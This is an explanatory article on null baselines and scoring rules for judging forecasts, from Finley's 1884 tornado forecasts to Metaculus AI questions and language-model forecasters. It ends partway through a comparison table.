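# Null baselines for judging AI forecasts and risk estimates: uniform, base-rate, shuffled and no-change predictions

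## What a null baseline is and what it measures

A null baseline is a prediction made by a fixed rule that uses no judgement about the particular question. Examples include answering 50% to everything, repeating the historical frequency of the event, and randomly reassigning a forecaster's own probabilities among the questions. Anyone can apply these rules without knowing the subject, so a forecaster has to score better than the rules do to show skill. Weather forecasters have argued over how to make this comparison since the 1880s, when a dispute about tornado forecasts raised most of the problems that people who judge forecasts still face.

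### Finley's tornado forecasts

In March 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, began an experimental programme of tornado forecasts for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Twice a day until the end of May he classed each district as favourable or unfavourable to tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, a history of the episode, pooled the results:

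| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Forecasters call the four inner cells hits (28), false alarms (72), misses (23) and correct negatives (2,680). Finley judged his forecasts by the share that were correct, which is (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%.

Two months after Finley published, the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that someone who predicted "no tornado" for every district and every period would have been right 2,752 times out of 2,803. They would have reached 98.2% accuracy, better than Finley, "without any study of the meteorological record". Halbert (2021), in *Library Series*, reprints the passage, in which Gilbert calls Finley's work encouraging before he objects to the arithmetic. Tornadoes are rare, so "no tornado"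 is an easy prediction to get right, but Finley had counted a correct "no tornado" as equal to a correct "tornado".

A skill score puts the comparison into one number. It is 1 minus the forecast's error divided by the error of a reference forecast, meaning whichever prediction the evaluator has chosen to compare against. Finley made 95 errors and the "no tornado" rule makes 51, so his skill score is 1 − 95/51 = −0.86. Counting correct forecasts instead of errors gives the same result:

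(2,708 − 2,752) / (2,803 − 2,752) = −44/51 = −0.86

A perfect forecaster scores 1 and a forecaster who only matches the reference scores 0. Finley is well below zero.

Finley did know something about tornadoes. The climatologist Wladimir Köppen looked at what followed each type of forecast, and Murphy gives the figures: a tornado came after 28% of Finley's tornado forecasts and after 0.9% of the others. Gilbert had made a related calculation. If Finley had scattered his 100 tornado forecasts at random, he could have expected 100 × 51 / 2,803 hits, or about 1.8, but he had 28.

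Finley's accuracy was lower because he forecast tornadoes on occasions when one was much more likely than usual but still less than 50% likely. Accuracy also counts a missed tornado and a false alarm as equally bad, although a miss usually does more harm. Suppose a miss does *k* times the harm of a false alarm. The total harm is then 72 + 23*k* for Finley's errors and 51*k* for those of the "no tornado" rule, so Finley's forecasts do less harm once *k* exceeds 72/28, or about 2.6. For almost any purpose tornado warnings serve, *k* is higher than that, so his forecasts were more useful than the rule despite their lower accuracy.

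The choice of reference matters as much as the choice of measure. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from the Centre for Australian Weather and Climate Research, reports a 36% improvement over random chance for Finley's forecasts. The reference is a forecaster who issues 100 tornado forecasts at random and gets about 2,655.6 of the 2,803 forecasts right on average, so the skill score is (2,708 − 2,655.6) / (2,803 − 2,655.6) = 0.36. This reference is easier to beat than Gilbert's because it predicts tornadoes as often as Finley did, about twice as often as they occurred, but without any of his knowledge. Reporting only the 0.36, or only the −0.86, would mislead readers.

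### Scoring probabilities

Part of Finley's trouble was that he had to choose between two words. A probability forecast is instead a number between 0 and 1, and has to be scored in a way that takes account of the number. The worked example from here on is the invented set of ten questions below, each about whether a particular kind of AI incident will happen within a year. Two of the ten resolve yes.

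| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference | Logarithm of the probability given to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | yes (1) | 0.09 | −0.36 |
| 2 | 0.4 | yes (1) | 0.36 | −0.92 |
| 3 | 0.4 | no (0) | 0.16 | −0.51 |
| 4 | 0.3 | no (0) | 0.09 | −0.36 |
| 5 | 0.2 | no (0) | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| 6 | 0.2 | no (0) | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| 7 | 0.1 | no (0) | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| 8 | 0.1 | no (0) | 0.01 | −0.11 |
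| 9 | 0.1 | no (0) | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| 10 | 0.1 | no (0) | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| Mean | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.082 | −0.30 |

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, here 0.82 / 10 = 0.082. Lower scores are better. The score is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he added the squared differences for both "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones.

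For a forecaster who only ever says 0 or 1, the Brier score is simply the share of errors: 95 / 2,803 = 0.034 for Finley, and 51 / 2,803 = 0.018 for the "no tornado" rule. With the benefit of hindsight one can translate his two phrases into the probabilities that they turned out to deserve, 28% and 0.9%. His Brier score then falls to 0.0153, while a constant forecast at the overall frequency of 1.8% scores 0.0179. Against that constant his skill score is about +0.14. The forecasts contain the same information as before, but the wording no longer hides it. (The mathematician M. H. Doolittle reached the same 0.14 in 1885 by multiplying two measures of association.)

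The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Question 1 scores ln 0.7 = −0.36, and the mean over the ten is −0.30. Higher scores are better, and the best possible score is 0. The log score penalizes false certainty much more than the Brier score does. A forecaster who gives probability zero to something that then happens scores minus infinity, and later forecasts can't raise the average. If "no tornado" means a probability of zero, Finley's forecasts and Gilbert's rule both score minus infinity.

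Forecasts of a number or a date are usually scored with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe it as the Brier score added up over every possible threshold. For a date forecast, the thresholds are the dates by which the event might have happened. As with the Brier score, lower is better. Suppose a forecaster splits her probability evenly between the start of 2028 and the start of 2030, and the event happens at the start of 2028. Throughout the next two years, the event has already happened but her forecast gives only a 0.5 probability that it has, so her CRPS is 0.5² × 2 = 0.5 years. If she had put all her probability on the start of 2030, she would have scored 2 years, because the CRPS of a single-date forecast is the time between the predicted date and the actual one.

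All of these scores reflect both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. The ten forecasts add up to 2.6 expected incidents and two occurred, which is close, but ten questions are far too few to test calibration. Discrimination is how much higher the probabilities are for events that happen than for events that do not. The mean forecast was 0.55 on the two questions that resolved yes and 0.19 on the eight that resolved no, a gap of 0.36. A constant forecast at the historical frequency can be perfectly calibrated with zero discrimination, so good calibration does not show that a forecaster can tell one case from another.

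### Why the score has to be proper

These comparisons can be trusted only if the score doesn't reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. A scoring rule is proper if stating her true belief gives a forecaster the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other statement gives a worse one. Brier worried about forecasters "playing the system", a problem that Murphy notes the participants in the 1880s debate had apparently not considered.

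Take a forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance. If her penalty is the plain distance between her number and the outcome, saying 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Saying 1.0 gives 0.30. She does better by claiming a certainty that she does not have. Squaring the distance removes the temptation, because 0.7 now costs 0.21 on average and 1.0 still costs 0.30. In general, if she believes *q* and states *p*, her expected Brier score is

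*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

She cannot control the first term, and the second is smallest when *p* = *q*. The log score and, for distributions with a finite mean, the CRPS are also strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery show that a score equal to the probability placed on the outcome is not strictly proper.

The choice of score can change whether a forecaster beats a null baseline. On the ten invented questions, the forecaster's mean absolute error is 0.24, while answering 0% every time gives 0.20 and so appears better. This happens because mean absolute error favours rounding every forecast down to zero when most answers are no. Under the Brier score, the forecaster does better, with 0.082 against 0.20 for answering 0% every time.

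Gneiting and Raftery point out that a skill score is generally improper even when the score inside it is proper, because the error of the reference forecast also depends on how the events turn out. They credit Murphy with showing in 1973 that, for the Brier score, the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. One can ignore this small flaw with hundreds of questions, but with ten it is safer to give the raw scores alongside the skill score.

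### Whether 0.082 is a good score

The forecaster's Brier score of 0.082 is near the good end of the scale, which runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), but it is almost useless by itself. Gilbert's "no tornado" rule scored 0.018. According to the verification guide that CAWCR hosts, the rarer the event, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without real skill.

Brier's own paper includes ten real forecasts of rain, which fell on three of the ten occasions. On the modern scale, these forecasts scored 0.095, compared with 0.082 for the AI forecaster on the ten invented questions. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21 on Brier's occasions, while a constant 20% scores 0.16 on the invented questions. The rain forecasters therefore removed 55% of the error of their constant, and the AI forecaster removed 49% of hers. The rain forecasters showed slightly more skill despite their worse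 score, because rain on three days in ten is harder to predict than incidents on two questions in ten. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations.

Brier's calculation favors the baseline because the constant 30% forecast uses a frequency that nobody knew until the period was over. A constant forecast based on a climatological estimate of 20% would score 0.22 instead of 0.21, and a forecaster who had foreseen a wetter period than usual would get some credit for it.

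Evaluations often test whether a forecaster is "good" in one sense and report the result as if it were another. A null baseline tests whether the forecaster has any skill, while a human comparator, such as a panel of experts or a rival forecaster, tests who is better. Suppose a pundit answered the same ten questions with complete certainty, said yes to three, and was right about one of those three. His two false alarms and one miss give him a Brier score of 0.30. Our forecaster easily beats him, but so does a blanket "no", which scores 0.20. Beating people is informative only to the extent that they are skilled, and comparing two forecasters doesn't show whether either would beat a constant prediction.

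A statistical null hypothesis differs from a null baseline, despite the similar name. It is the assumption that forecasts and outcomes are unrelated, and the test measures how often luck alone would produce a result as good as the one observed. If Finley's tornado forecasts had been scattered at random, he would have had 1.8 hits on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.3. He had 28, about twenty standard deviations more. Tornadoes cluster, so the 2,803 forecasts are not independent and the true figure is less extreme, but luck is still not a serious explanation. Yet always forecasting "no tornado" would have been more accurate, which was Gilbert's point, and an evaluator who reported only that the association was statistically significant would have missed it.

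A forecaster can also beat a null baseline by a wide margin on a handful of questions by chance. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of the World Meteorological Organization, advises putting error bounds on verification results, especially for rare events, where samples are typically small. In the ten-question example, if the incident to which the forecaster gave 70% had not happened, her Brier score would have risen from 0.082 to 0.122, while a constant forecast of 20% would have scored 0.10. That one change would have lowered her skill score from +0.49 to −0.22.

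## Constant and uniform predictions

The simplest null baseline gives the same probability to every question. Its Brier score depends on only two numbers: the constant *c* that it repeats and the base rate *b*, which is the share of questions that resolve yes. Each question that resolves yes costs (1 − *c*)² and each question that resolves no costs *c*², so the average is

*b*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *b*)*c*² = *b*(1 − *b*) + (*c* − *b*)²

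The term *b*(1 − *b*) is the same for every constant, and (*c* − *b*)² is the error added by choosing a constant other than the base rate. Because this difference is squared, a rough estimate of the base rate is nearly as good as an exact one. An estimate that is off by ten percentage points adds only 0.01.

The forecaster had a Brier score of 0.082 and a log score of −0.30 on the ten invented questions about AI incidents, two of which resolved yes. The usual constants score as follows on the same questions.

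| Constant | Brier score | Log score | Forecaster's Brier skill score against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 | −0.69 | +0.67 |
| 0% ("always no") | 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 | minus infinity | +0.59 |
| 20% (the base rate) | 0.16 | −0.50 | +0.49 |

Answering 50% to every question gives a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the base rate is, so an evaluator needs no data to calculate it. It is a weak baseline, though. Answering 0% every time scores better whenever fewer than a quarter of the questions resolve yes, and answering the base rate every time scores better unless exactly half do.

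If a forecaster can only answer yes or no, the best constant prediction also depends on how harmful each kind of error is, as Briggs and Ruppert show for weather forecasts in *Assessing the Skill of Yes/No Forecasts for Markov Observations*. On the ten questions, "always no" misses two incidents and "always yes" raises eight false alarms. If a miss does more than four times the harm of a false alarm, "always yes" does less harm overall, and "always no" is the easier baseline for a warning system to beat.

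### What "uniform" means

People use "uniform", "random" and "chance" for several different baselines. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Drawing a new probability for each question, evenly between 0 and 1, scores 1/3 on average, because the scatter of the draws adds their variance of 1/12 to the 0.25. Metaculus, a platform where thousands of people make probability forecasts, gives both figures in an analysis of its own record. A forecaster with a Brier score of 0.30 has beaten random guessing but would have done better to answer 50% every time. (Seismologists have another use for the word: their uniform model assumes the same earthquake rate everywhere.)

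For a question about a number or a date, "uniform" means an even distribution over a range. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 1 and the outcome is *y*. The forecast gives a probability of *x* that the outcome is below *x*, so its squared error is *x*² at thresholds below *y* and (1 − *x*)² at thresholds above it. Adding these up gives the CRPS:

∫₀^*y* *x*² d*x* + ∫_*y*^1 (1 − *x*)² d*x* = (*y*³ + (1 − *y*)³) / 3

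On a range scaled from 0 to 1, a uniform forecast has a CRPS of 0.083 if the outcome falls in the middle and 0.333 if it falls at either end. If outcomes are spread evenly, the average is 1/6, or 0.167. This is well below the Brier score of 0.25 for a constant 50% forecast, because CRPS averages the Brier score over every threshold in the range, and many thresholds are easy. For example, most outcomes lie above the lowest twentieth of the range, and the uniform forecast gives this a 95% chance. A CRPS of 0.15 is therefore much less impressive than a Brier score of 0.15.

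Whoever writes the question chooses the range, and the range determines how hard the baseline is to beat. In the earlier example of a date forecast, the event happened at the start of 2028, and a forecaster who had put all her probability on the start of 2030 had a CRPS of 2 years. An even distribution from the start of 2026 to the start of 2036 scores 1.7 years, which is slightly better. If the range runs to 2066 instead, the even distribution scores 11.4 years. Her skill score is therefore −0.15 against the shorter range and +0.83 against the longer one. Some analysts forecast AI dates with a constant yearly chance of the event, which needs no end date, but someone still has to choose that chance.

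A uniform baseline also depends on the scale. For a question about the computing power used to train a model, with a range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁸ operations, a distribution that is even in operations puts 90% of its probability above 10²⁷, while one that is even in powers of ten puts 25% there. Some Metaculus questions also let forecasters place probability beyond the ends of the range, so the evaluator has to decide how much of the baseline's probability to put there.

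Multiple-choice questions have the same problem, because the baseline depends on how the options are divided. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the chance baseline as a probability of 1/*N* on each of *N* options. One question in *FutureEval spring results*, a report on a 2026 contest between professional forecasters and bots, asked where March 2026 would rank among the warmest Marches on record. The options were warmest, second or third, fourth to tenth, and outside the top ten. The chance baseline gives each of them 25%. But a rank drawn at random from more than a century of Marches would fall outside the top ten over 90% of the time, and anyone who knows about global warming would give that option a far lower probability. The 25% depends only on the number of options, not on the temperature record or the climate trend. If the question had merged "warmest" with "second or third", the baseline's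 probability for a top-three March would have dropped from 50% to 33%.

### Metaculus's record on AI questions

In 2023 Metaculus scored two aggregate forecasts on every resolved question in its AI categories, which comprised 64 yes/no questions and 88 about a number or a date. The Community Prediction is a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to users with good records and pushes the result towards 0 or 1, to correct for crowds' tendency to be too cautious. Each score is an average over the time the question was open.

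| | Brier score | Skill score against 50% | CRPS | Skill score against an even distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | +0.17 | 0.096 | +0.44 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | +0.27 | 0.103 | +0.40 |
| Null baseline | 0.25 | 0 | 0.172 | 0 |

Metaculus concluded that both aggregates "robustly outperform naïve baselines". On the numeric questions, this result is unlikely to be luck. When Metaculus resampled the questions to see how much the scores might vary, fewer than one resample in a thousand scored as badly as the even distribution. But the even distribution is easy to beat if forecasters already know that parts of the range are implausible.

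The yes/no result was more controversial. Metaculus was replying to Grilo (2023), who in *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* had called the Community Prediction's score of 0.237 on AI questions close to random. He took that score from the platform's track-record page. He also calculated a baseline that was harder to beat. In his sample, 36.5% of AI questions had resolved yes, so predicting 36.5% every time would have scored 0.365 × 0.635 = 0.232. The Community Prediction did slightly worse than that, while the Metaculus Prediction, at 0.168 on the same page, did much better.

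Replying for Metaculus, Mühlbacher and Scoblic objected that the 0.237 came from a small subset of the AI questions, and that the full set gave 0.207. They argued that 0.207 is a respectable score on hard questions. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores *p*(1 − *p*) on average when an event's probability is *p*, which is worse than 0.207 for any probability between about 30% and 70%. In a simulation that treated the community's probabilities as exactly right, the community scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. They concluded that nobody can call the forecasts near chance if the data can't rule out perfect calibration.

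That conclusion doesn't follow, because a constant forecast at the right base rate is perfectly calibrated too. The simulation shows that good forecasting can produce a score of 0.207, but the dispute was over whether a constant forecast can too. A constant forecast at the base rate scores 0.207 if 29% or 71% of the questions resolve yes, and 0.182 if 24% or 76% do. The analysis doesn't report what share of its 64 questions resolved yes. If it was the 36.5% that Grilo found in his sample, the skill scores fall from +0.17 and +0.27 to +0.11 and +0.22. Both are still positive, but the community's is small for a sample of 64 questions.

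A separate set of questions gave similar results. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on AI progress from Metaculus, and Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 questions that had resolved. He used a version of the log score that gives zero to an even distribution over a question's range. About 70% of the Metaculus Predictions scored above zero when their questions closed, and the average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numeric questions on the site. Prieto concluded that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance". Most of these forecasts were due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT, so they are evidence about an earlier period of AI forecasting.

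### Base rates known in advance

Like the 30% constant for Brier's rain forecasts, Grilo's 36.5% has the advantage of hindsight. His follow-up, *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors* (2023), removed that advantage. For each question he counted the earlier questions that shared a category with it and had resolved by the time it opened. He then applied Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of a yes as

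(1 + number that resolved yes) / (2 + number that resolved)

The rule gives 50% when there are no earlier questions and 33% when three of ten earlier questions resolved yes. A forecaster could have used this null baseline at the time of the forecast.

| | AI questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of succession | 0.248 | 0.247 |
| Community Prediction | 0.210 | 0.127 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.160 | 0.122 |

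The rule did barely better than always answering 50%. In hindsight, a constant 34%, the share of all questions that resolved yes, would have scored 0.224. The categories were often small and the mix of questions changed over time, which probably explains most of the gap. Grilo also tried a version that moved steadily towards 0 or 1 as the closing date approached, and it scored 0.285 on AI questions, worse than always answering 50%.

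Metaculus comfortably beats the realistic baseline, and on AI questions the Metaculus Prediction's error is about 35% lower than the baseline's. The comparison is slightly uneven because Grilo's rule covers 56 AI questions and the Metaculus scores cover 64. The rule beat the community in two groups of seven AI questions each, scoring 0.144 against 0.203 in one and 0.200 against 0.219 in the other, but seven questions are too few to support a firm conclusion.

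Hindsight helps less as the number of questions grows. Suppose every question has the same true chance *p* of resolving yes. A constant fitted to the *n* test questions has an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 1/*n*), while a constant equal to the frequency in *n* earlier questions has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*)(1 + 1/*n*). With a true chance of 20% and ten questions, the expected scores are 0.144 and 0.176. With a thousand questions, the two are almost equal, provided the true chance has not changed.

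In *Measuring forecast skill*, a study of how weather forecasters calculate skill scores, Hamill and Juras (2006) recommend taking the base rate from a long series of independent data. If no such series exists, they suggest cross-validation, which leaves each case out of the data used to calculate its base rate. On the ten invented questions, cross-validation gives a probability of 1/9 to each question that resolved yes, because one of the other nine resolved yes, and 2/9 to each that resolved no. This raises the baseline's Brier score from 0.16 to 0.198 and the forecaster's skill score against it from +0.49 to +0.58.

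### A claimed 26% improvement over chance

Readers can use the constant-forecast formula to check published claims with very little information. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (Soru and Marshall, 2025) reports a Brier score of 0.186 for an AI forecasting system and describes it as "a +26% improvement over random chance". Chance here means 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time.

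In February 2024, Soru and Marshall's system generated 150 possible future events on 15 topics from recent news and trends. OpenAI's GPT-4o then estimated each event's probability, and the system averaged the model's possible answers, weighted by how likely the model was to give each one. In October 2024, an automated fact-checker checked which events had happened. Soru and Marshall discarded events that had already happened when the forecasts were made. They used half of the remaining events to adjust the probabilities and the other 72 for the test.

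A constant forecast scores 0.186 if about 25% or about 75% of the events happen. The text of the paper never states what share did, and the meaning of the result depends on it:

| Events that happened, out of 72 | Brier score of a constant at that share | Skill score of a system that scores 0.186 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or 63 | 0.109 | −0.70 |
| 18 or 54 | 0.188 | +0.01 |
| 27 or 45 | 0.234 | +0.21 |
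| 36 | 0.250 | +0.26 |

The claimed 26% is therefore the most favourable figure in the table, and it is correct only if the events split evenly. There is no particular reason to expect an even split when a model generates events by extending current trends, since it might produce mostly safe continuations or mostly bold ones.

Soru and Marshall also compare their system with plain GPT-4o, which scored 0.236 on the same events. That comparison doesn't establish skill, because plain GPT-4o could itself have done worse than a constant forecast. The adjustment step is a further complication, because it used the training half to learn how to convert the model's raw numbers into final probabilities. If three quarters of the training events had happened, the system could have learned to move every forecast towards 75%, and would then have gained on plain GPT-4o without getting any better at telling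 which events would happen. The system may still have skill, but the paper doesn't report the constant forecast's score needed to check, which could be calculated by counting the yes outcomes among the 72 events.

One way to avoid the problem is to force the base rate to 50%. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) did this for Autocast, a set of forecasting questions for testing language models, by adding a negated copy of every true/false question. Exactly half of the true/false questions then resolve yes, so no constant prediction can score better than 0.25. But a slightly more elaborate rule can still exploit the original imbalance. If 36.5% of the original questions had resolved yes, a program that answered 36.5% to ordinary questions and 63.5% to those containing a negation would score 0.232 without understanding any of them.

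### Rare events

For rare events, comparing a forecaster's score with that of a constant 50% prediction is almost meaningless. The table below shows the scores of various constant predictions on a large set of questions, 1% of which resolve yes.

| Constant | Brier score | Skill score against 50% | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0 | −0.693 |
| 10% | 0.0180 | +0.93 | −0.127 |
| 1% (the base rate) | 0.0099 | +0.96 | −0.056 |
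| 0.1% | 0.0100 | +0.96 | −0.070 |
| 0% | 0.0100 | +0.96 | minus infinity |

A forecaster who overstates the risk tenfold on every question still appears to remove 93% of the error. The Brier score also hardly distinguishes "1%" from "impossible", although the difference can matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to take precautions. The log score does distinguish them, because a forecaster who always says "impossible" gets an infinite penalty if the event happens even once, and no later forecasts can offset it.

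Forecasting platforms soften this by limiting how extreme a probability can be. On a yes/no question, Metaculus's Baseline score is a rescaled log score, equal to 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*), where *p* is the probability given to what happened. Answering 50% scores 0 and a perfect forecast would score 100, but probabilities are limited to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so scores range from −897 to +99.9. One mistake at these limits therefore cancels about nine equally confident successes, and answering 0.1% to everything beats answering 50% only if fewer than about one question in ten resolves yes. Builders of forecasting bots seem to guard against such losses by setting their own limits. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of several analyses, reports that capping probabilities at a maximum and minimum was the practice that most distinguished the better performers among winning bots in a late-2025 Metaculus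 contest.

Even the log score penalizes "always no" only if at least one of the events happens. If 100 independent questions each have a 1% chance of resolving yes, there is a 37% chance that they all resolve no, which gives "always no" a perfect score by every measure. Zou and colleagues quote a remark by Nassim Taleb and Philip Tetlock that nobody has worked out how to run a forecasting tournament for probabilities below 1%, and that the participants might not live long enough to finish one.

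Calibration is also a poor guide here. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the others. Her calibration is worse, since one in five of her 10% forecasts came true, but her forecasts are clearly more useful. Her Brier score is slightly better than that of the constant 1% forecast, at 0.0085 against 0.0099, a skill score of +0.14. Her log score is −0.032 against −0.056, a 43% smaller penalty. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score, the log score and calibration together. For rare events, the log score best shows what the forecaster knew.

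### Pooling questions with different base rates

So far each set of questions has had a single base rate. Real sets mix questions about close elections with questions about disasters, so a single constant prediction for the whole set is too easy to beat.

Hamill and Juras explain the problem with an imaginary planet that is all ocean except for two small islands. Forecasters on each island can only repeat that island's usual range of temperatures. The event to forecast is a temperature above zero. The mean temperature is +1 on one island and −1 on the other, with a standard deviation of 1 on both, so the event happens on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one. Forecasters who repeat their own island's frequency have a Brier score of 0.84 × 0.16, or about 0.134. Across both islands the event happens half the time, so a constant forecast based on the pooled data scores 0.25.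 Measured against that constant, the forecasters appear to have a skill score of +0.47, even though they have no skill.

The size of the error follows from the constant-forecast formula. If the groups have different base rates, then

score of the pooled constant = average score of the groups' own constants + variance of the base rates between groups

For the islands this is 0.134 + 0.116 = 0.25. The false skill is the variance between groups divided by the pooled constant's score, so it grows as the groups become less alike. In Hamill and Juras's simulation of 40,000 days per island, the reported skill rose steadily as they made the two climates more different. They found the same problem in 25 winters of real rain and snow forecasts across the United States, using a standard skill measure called the equitable threat score. Pooling all locations gave about 0.415, while scoring places with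 similar climates together and then averaging gave about 0.28.

The same error can occur in tests of AI forecasters. Paleka and colleagues describe a set of 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. The pooled base rate is 27.5%, and predicting that for every question scores 0.199. A program that only sorted the questions into the two groups and answered 50% or 5% accordingly would score 0.149, giving it a skill score of +0.25.

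Whether that skill is false depends on what the forecaster had to work out. On the islands, anyone can look up the local frequency, so repeating it takes no judgement. Questions about new technology often have no such record, and recognizing that a dramatic-sounding event belongs with the 5% group may be a real part of forecasting. An evaluator should still report this ability separately from the ability to tell which of the 5% events will happen. CAWCR's verification guide also warns that pooling samples can mask variation within them.

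Hamill and Juras suggest calculating the score separately for each group and, if a single number is needed, averaging the groups' skill scores. The choice of average can change which forecaster ranks first. In the mixed set of 100 questions, suppose one forecaster is perfect on the rare events and has no skill on the coin-tosses, while another has no skill on the rare events but cuts the coin-toss error from 0.25 to 0.15. The coin-toss specialist has the better plain Brier score, 0.099 against 0.125. Averaging the two groups' skill scores reverses the order, with (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.50 for the rare-event specialist and (0 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.20 for the coin-toss specialist. Neither average is wrong, but choosing one sets how much rare events count relative to common ones, even if the evaluator hasn't decided how much they should.

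Another remedy is to change the question so that every group has the same base rate, for example by asking whether each island will be warmer than its own median. Hamill and Juras also recommend first scoring the groups' own base rates with the same calculation used for the real forecasts, to check that the skill score is zero.

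## Shuffled predictions and permutation tests

A shuffled forecast randomly reassigns a forecaster's probabilities among the questions. Unlike a constant prediction, it contains exactly as many 10%s and 40%s as she gave, so it removes only her knowledge of which questions called for which probabilities. A permutation test compares her real score with the scores of many shuffles to estimate the chance of scoring at least as well by assigning the same probabilities at random.

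### How the test works

The evaluator takes four steps:

1. Score the real forecasts.
2. Leave the outcomes in place, reassign the probabilities at random, and score the result.
3. Repeat step 2 many times and record each score separately.
4. Average the recorded scores to get the shuffled baseline, and count the share of shuffles that scored at least as well as the real forecasts. That share is the p-value.

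With only ten questions, the evaluator can list every possibility instead of drawing at random. Shuffling the probabilities is equivalent to keeping them in place and moving the two yes outcomes, which can fall on ten questions in 45 ways. Across these arrangements, the score depends only on the sum of the probabilities assigned to the two yes questions.

| Sum of the probabilities on the two yes questions | Brier score | Number of placements |
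|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (the real forecasts) | 0.082 | 2 |
| 1.0 | 0.102 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.122 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.142 | 5 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.162 to 0.182 | 6 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.202 to 0.222 | 15 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.242 to 0.262 | 14 |

No placement scores better than the forecaster's own 0.082. Two of the 45 placements get that score because she gave 40% to both question 2 and question 3, so p = 2/45 = 0.044. If her forecasts had nothing to do with the outcomes, she would still do this well about 4% of the time. The probability that she has no skill is a different quantity, because it also depends on how likely she was to have skill before anyone saw the scores.

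Ten of the 45 placements score below 0.16, the score for answering 20% every time, so someone who assigned these ten probabilities to the questions at random would beat the best possible constant forecast 22% of the time. The p-value is also sensitive to a single outcome. If question 1 had resolved no, question 2 would have been the only yes, and three of the ten possible placements of that yes would have scored at least as well, raising the p-value from 0.044 to 0.30.

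### What a shuffle scores on average

An evaluator who only wants the baseline doesn't need to shuffle anything, because a formula gives the average. On a question with outcome *y*, a shuffle supplies a random draw from the forecaster's own probabilities. The expected squared difference between that draw and the outcome is

Var(*p*) + (mean *p* − *y*)²

where Var(*p*) is the variance of her probabilities. The second term is the score of a constant forecast at her average probability. Averaged over all the questions, it equals (mean *p* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the base rate, as with any constant. The expected score of a shuffle is therefore

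Var(*p*) + (mean *p* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*)

On the ten questions this is 0.0344 + 0.0036 + 0.16 = 0.198. The real score has the same three terms and one more, which the shuffle removes:

real score = expected score of a shuffle − 2Cov(*p*, *y*)

The covariance, Cov(*p*, *y*), is the average of *p* × *y* minus the product of the two averages. Here it is 0.11 − 0.26 × 0.20 = 0.058, and twice that is 0.116, the difference between 0.198 and 0.082. The covariance also equals *b*(1 − *b*) times the gap between the mean forecast on yes questions and the mean forecast on no questions, which was 0.36, so forecasts beat the shuffle exactly when they discriminate, meaning they are higher on average for yes questions than for no questions.

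This breakdown of the Brier score comes from the psychologist J. Frank Yates. In *External Correspondence* (1982), he wrote that the covariance "indexes the heart of forecasting skill", and complained that researchers concentrated on calibration, perhaps at the expense of more important qualities. He also pointed out an apparent paradox. Variance in the forecasts worsens the score, so a forecaster should seemingly vary her numbers as little as possible, but if she doesn't vary them at all, the covariance is also zero. She should vary them only as much as her knowledge justifies.

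Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, rearranges the same terms so that none can be negative. Of the forecaster's 0.082, about 0.046 comes from her forecasts varying less than the outcomes, 0.032 from the correlation between them being 0.78 instead of 1, and 0.004 from her average being too high. For a given correlation, the Brier score is best when the standard deviation of the forecasts equals the correlation times that of the outcomes, so making forecasts vary as much as outcomes is best only when the correlation is 1.

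### Why evaluators need both a shuffle and a constant

The formula also shows that a shuffle is never harder to beat, on average, than a constant forecast at the base rate, because the constant scores *b*(1 − *b*) and the shuffle scores that plus two penalties. A forecaster beats the constant only if twice her covariance exceeds the sum of the two penalties. The table compares four forecasters on the ten questions, including the pundit who predicted yes on three with complete certainty and was right about one.

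| Forecaster | Brier score | Average of her or his shuffles | p-value |
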